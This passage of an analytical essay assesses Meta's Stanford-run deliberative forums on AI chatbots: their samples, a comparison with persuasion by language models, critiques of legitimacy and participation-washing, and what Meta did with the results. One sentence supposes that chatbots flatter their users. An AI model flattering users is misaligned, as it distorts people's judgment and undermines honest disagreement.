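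If the events do make people more positive about AI, there are at least two possible explanations. Participants may have learned about benefits they hadn't known of, or tried the products themselves. In 2023, the share of Americans who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the surveys. Alternatively, the events may work partly as promotion, since a technology company sponsors them and the agenda is mostly about how to design its product. The control group's answers would not distinguish between these explanations, but they would show how large the effect is. Stanford may already have the data, since the control group completed both surveys.

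### Comparison with conversations with AI

In an unusual outside check, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked them about 65 proposals from four earlier Deliberative Polls. More than half of the proposals came from Meta's 2023 forum. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic with one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The rest talked to a model about travel.

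The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. They generally moved opinions in the same direction as the Deliberative Polls had. This association was significant both for Meta's proposals and for the others, which covered climate, taxes, benefits and voting. The travel conversations showed no such association, so chatbot use alone does not explain the result. The six models had very similar effects.

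The study tests language models against Deliberative Polling as the standard. The models did not have Stanford's briefing materials or experts, yet they shifted opinion in broadly the same direction as the polls. This is some evidence that the 2023 shifts were not just a product of how Meta and Stanford presented the arguments. The evidence is limited because models and briefing writers could share the same biases, and the models may have learned from the published results. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who choose a poll's materials cannot be completely neutral.

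After a weekend of discussion in the Deliberative Polls, participants' opinions were less spread out and the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed. Neither change occurred among people who talked to a model. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that models flatter their users, while strangers in a video call are more willing to disagree.

### Whose opinion is it?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to using mini-publics as a substitute for the public, and her objection would apply even if a poll had a perfect sample and a large control group. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (Lafont 2017), she argues that giving such bodies, including Deliberative Polls, the power to decide would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. Her criticism is about deliberative bodies in politics and does not mention Meta.

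Lafont argues that when deliberation works, participants start out resembling the public, then learn things and change their minds. Their views no longer match the public's, because everyone else's views have stayed the same. Asking the rest of the population to accept the result means asking them to defer to conclusions that nobody has persuaded them of, which Lafont calls blind deference. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, also compares the idea that participants are "citizen-representatives" to the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. Lee (2024), in *Empowered Mini-Publics*, considers her objection one of the more persuasive criticisms of giving mini-publics binding powers.

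Fishkin relies on his claim about what the public would think under good conditions, and adds that the people left out still belong to the population the sample represents. In *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics* (2020), he also resists Lafont's demand for a solution that involves everyone. He has long argued that democratic reform faces a trilemma, because political equality, mass participation and deliberation are very hard to achieve together. A mini-public gives up mass participation to get the other two. In the longer run, he hopes to bring far more people into deliberation, using the automated platform that ran Meta's discussions.

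Meta's forums have no binding power, so Lafont's argument against binding powers does not apply to them directly, but her point about whose opinion the poll records still does. Before deliberating, 43.7% of the American participants favoured letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, and afterwards 34.0% did. If the sample was good, the first figure is the better estimate of what Americans thought in October 2023, and the second is an estimate of what they would have thought after a weekend of study. A company can reasonably design its chatbot around the second figure, but it would be wrong to tell users that the second figure shows what they think.

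## What the companies did with the results

Meta held its 2023 chatbot forum without committing to any particular follow-up. Some participants whom Democracy Technologies observed were unsure why Meta was consulting them or what would happen to their answers. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told the outlet that "the commitment is very real" and accepted that people would want to see proof. Meta has since published some evidence, but it is thin for most of the forums. Where Meta does name a product change, outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have made it anyway.

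### Participation-washing

Participation-washing means consulting the public to make a decision look democratic without giving participants influence over it. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warned AI researchers against it two years before Meta's first forum. The paper also applies the term to companies profiting from people's unpaid work, such as labelling images to prove they are not robots.

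The part of their argument relevant to the forums is about short projects in which designers consult various groups but make no lasting commitment to them. Such workshops become performative, they write, when the experts in charge ignore the participants' recommendations. They mention this danger in city planning, where some authorities require a workshop before granting a permit. Meta's forums are short consultations, but whether they are performative depends on what Meta did afterwards.

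People who work on public participation in AI have the same worry. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed twelve of them between September 2022 and January 2023, nine of whom worked at AI companies. Two used the term "participation washing". An interviewee at a large company recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Interviewees also saw little reason for a company to publish its methods, since it might regard them as intellectual property. *Going public* concludes that companies' efforts were piecemeal, gave participants no power to decide anything and had little lasting effect.

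Twelve anonymous interviews, mostly with people already interested in the subject, cannot show how common any of this is. The interviews also took place before Meta's first forum on AI. Stanford's publication of the poll results offers some protection against the worst conduct the interviewees described, but it does not stop a company from ignoring those results.

### How much power participants had

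Aviv Ovadya, who has long urged technology companies to let representative groups of the public deliberate on their policies, observed Meta's programme and was an unpaid adviser to it. Ovadya had also worked with Twitter on a similar pilot, which stalled when the company changed hands in 2022. In *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, Ovadya (2023) calls the metaverse forum "far from perfect, including in its democratic bona fides", but considers it a valuable first step because it showed that such processes can work if they have enough resources and power.

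Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for the missing ingredient, power:

- **Level 0:** the company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** a democratic process informs the company, which chooses when to hold it and what to ask.
- **Level 2:** the process produces a complete decision, and the company carries it out unless it amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria set in advance.
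- **Level 3:** the decision binds the company, as long as it is feasible.
- **Level 4:** a binding process starts automatically when some condition is met, such as a plan to deploy a new model.
- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

They put Meta's AI forums at level 1. Two of the fourteen authors worked at Meta AI, so this is hardly a hostile verdict.

Meta has given more power to its Oversight Board, though the board was not designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues place the board's rulings on individual posts at level 4. Its advice on wider policy is only at level 1, and Meta can decline to follow it. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta drew criticism for not acting on the board's recommendation to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, who had posted videos threatening his opponents with violence.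 Meta could probably reject the views of its 1,545 poll participants more easily than those of a permanent board with well-known members, since the participants go home after a weekend and have no organisation to complain through.

Giving the polls more power would not necessarily be better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a badly made decision. Given the weaknesses of the samples, I would be wary of any rule that made the 2023 percentages binding.

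A level 2 forum would be more realistic, but it would have to produce more detailed recommendations than a Deliberative Poll does. Majority support for letting chatbots use past conversations with disclosure leaves open how long Meta may keep those conversations and what the notice should say. Meta could move partway toward such a forum by stating beforehand which results would make it drop a feature and on what grounds it would overrule participants.

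Ovadya and colleagues also intend the scale to expose organisations that claim to be more democratic than they are. Meta mostly avoids overclaiming, because it usually says the forums inform its decisions, which is what level 1 means. It claims more on its wearables page, where it calls such consultations essential for giving people "a voice in shaping" the technology's future.

### What Meta reports

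Meta describes the forums' effects in its online Transparency Center, on pages that it last updated between March and June 2026.

| Forum | Effect that Meta reports |
|---|---|
| Climate misinformation, 2022 | None named on the overview page |
| Metaverse, 2022 | "Mute assist", a speech-detection tool |
| AI chatbots, 2023 | User notifications, the approach to chatbot memory, a more neutral default |
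| AI agents, 2024 | No product change named |
| AI agents, 2025 (Industry-Wide Forum) | No product change named |
| AI wearables, 2025 | Product teams receive briefings |

The most specific entry is mute assist, which automatically detects speech in the public worlds of Horizon, Meta's virtual-reality platform. Meta says the forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer the tool to the people who create those worlds. If creators can choose whether to use it, as this wording suggests, they keep part of the responsibility for preventing harassment. The forum had asked how much of that responsibility belongs to platform owners.

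Meta's claims about the chatbot forum are larger and vaguer. When the company released the results in April 2024, its governance director wrote only that they could "help plan for future work" (Broxmeyer, in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). Two years later, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the results with helping to shape some of the company's "most foundational choices" in product design. It does not date the choices or name the products, and it seldom connects a choice to a specific result.

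When Meta does cite a result, it overstates the agreement. It describes an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know, but about three-quarters of the American participants agreed. The neutral default is harder to trace to a result. Americans were split on humanlike chatbots, which could be a reason for a neutral default, but Meta does not say this was its reasoning. Meta also says that participants stressed the needs of vulnerable users. That point probably came from the group discussions, since none of the rated items mentioned children.

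Meta uses the 2024 results differently, mainly to argue for the direction it wants to take. It reports that the public in the five countries broadly "supports a vision for personalized AI", then describes a future of "personal superintelligence" suited to each individual. It includes the participants' condition that users should have transparency and control, but names nothing that it built, changed or abandoned because of the results.

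It is unclear what the other five companies did after the Industry-Wide Forum. Meta does not report a product change at any of them. Some findings would be easy to follow up. For example, PayPal could state whether its agents ask for the user's approval before they pay, as participants preferred.

The wearables forum didn't meet until November 2025, and hardware takes a long time to design, so it is too early to fault Meta for not changing its products. A briefing is at least a sign that the results reached the people who make the glasses.

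### The promises of April 2025

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced improvements to the programme along with the 2024 results, in response to what it called important feedback. Meta would disclose more about how it was acting on the forums' results and would update its pages throughout the year. The lab would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to share the findings and Meta's response. Meta would also support independent researchers from around the world to evaluate the forums' data and present their work at a conference later in 2025.

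Meta has partly kept its promise of disclosure for the chatbot forum. It has not kept it for the 2024 forum; 17 months after the event, the forum's page still listed no effect. It is unclear whether the calls and the conference took place, and Meta mentions neither in its June 2026 overview. The calls matter because participants who know what they recommended are well placed to notice if the company's account of it is wrong. The independent research would be a good check on the polls, but the forums' data cannot show what happened afterwards in Meta's product meetings.

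The outside study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. One promise was to support initiatives that help citizens understand AI. The study gave Meta no credit for its chatbot forum, on the grounds that the forum let people share their views but did not improve their understanding.

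This is a little harsh on the event, since the American participants did learn something about chatbots. But it is a fair judgment on public education, because 1,545 people in four countries are a tiny part of the public. The study's recommendations are more useful. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did about each commitment, perhaps six months after making it, so that outsiders can see whether they behaved differently than they would have without it. Outsiders cannot make that comparison from Meta's pages on the forums.

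### Findings and conduct

Another approach is to compare what participants wanted with what Meta later did. The comparison is informative, but it cannot prove that the forum influenced Meta or that Meta ignored it.

Chang and colleagues reported that most of the American participants wanted users to be able to see and delete their chat history. Consistent with this, Meta lets users delete what its assistant remembers, but it had other reasons to do so. Many users would expect it, and European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased.

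Meta's use of people's online activity is harder to reconcile with the results. American participants were much more supportive when the proposal required the user's permission. In January 2025, Meta's assistant began using information from people's Facebook and Instagram accounts, reportedly with no way to opt out. Meta could reply that users give permission when they accept its terms of service, but I doubt many participants had this in mind.

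 Meta's account of the chatbot forum covers memory but leaves out online activity.

Large majorities in every country had wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages an error and said it had removed them. The forum had not asked about children, so the guidelines did not contradict any finding about them, but they are hard to reconcile with those majorities or with Meta's statement that participants' concern for vulnerable users has informed its strategy. Perhaps that concern reached the product teams but not the people who wrote the guidelines. Groves and colleagues found that responsibility for participation was often scattered within AI companies in a similar way.

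### Why influence is hard to verify

In its defence, Meta says it deliberately asked about principles. Chatbots change quickly, so advice about a particular feature in 2023 might have been useless a year later. But a preference for knowing what data a chatbot uses applies just as well to the agents of 2026. Meta says it can return to such input over time and apply it to many decisions. This is a sensible way to get lasting value from an expensive event.

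The generality of the input also makes the claim of influence almost impossible to test. Meta could cite the same principle of disclosure to support either a single notice at registration or a reminder with every reply. It also has no deadline for acting, so no one can say that it has failed to. General input may be less useful inside a company as well. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues had brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in general terms. The discussion lacked focus, and the company did not think it had a useful impact. The interviewee suggested building such discussions around specific technologies.

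Meta could make its claims easier to check without giving up any power. Before a forum, it could name a decision that was still open and say which way it was leaning. Afterwards, it could list the popular proposals it had rejected and explain why. Its pages on the AI forums list no such rejections, although there must have been some. For example, in 2023 most of the American participants backed personalisation, and most also backed standardised responses. No product could fully satisfy both majorities, so Meta had to choose. Outsiders would learn more from its reasons for that choice than from another list of findings it agreed with.

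### When a regulator requires consultation

Companies sponsored Deliberative Polls long before Meta did. In the 1990s, several electric utilities in Texas used them because the state regulator required utilities to consult their customers when planning power supplies. Like Meta, the utilities had an interest in the outcome, but they were also accountable to the regulator for their plans.

Defenders of Deliberative Polling credit these polls with encouraging the growth of wind power in Texas. In 1999 the state legislature passed a law requiring new renewable capacity. The same law opened much of the electricity market to competition, and many interests influenced it, so the sequence of events does not show how much the polls contributed.

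The Texas polls do not fit well on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose, where a process starts automatically only once its results are binding. The utilities were required to consult, but the results were only advisory. Required consultation with advisory results may suit AI companies better than binding polls would, given how uncertain the survey results are. It would also partly address Siu's concession that voluntary experiments are not enough.

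A legal duty to consult could still produce empty exercises, like the planning workshops that Sloane and colleagues describe. Much would depend on whether the regulator examined the company's response. Texas utilities were then regulated monopolies, used to submitting their plans to the state. Meta does not need comparable approval in the United States to change what its chatbot remembers, so lawmakers would have to decide who should receive its explanation and what they could do if the explanation was poor.
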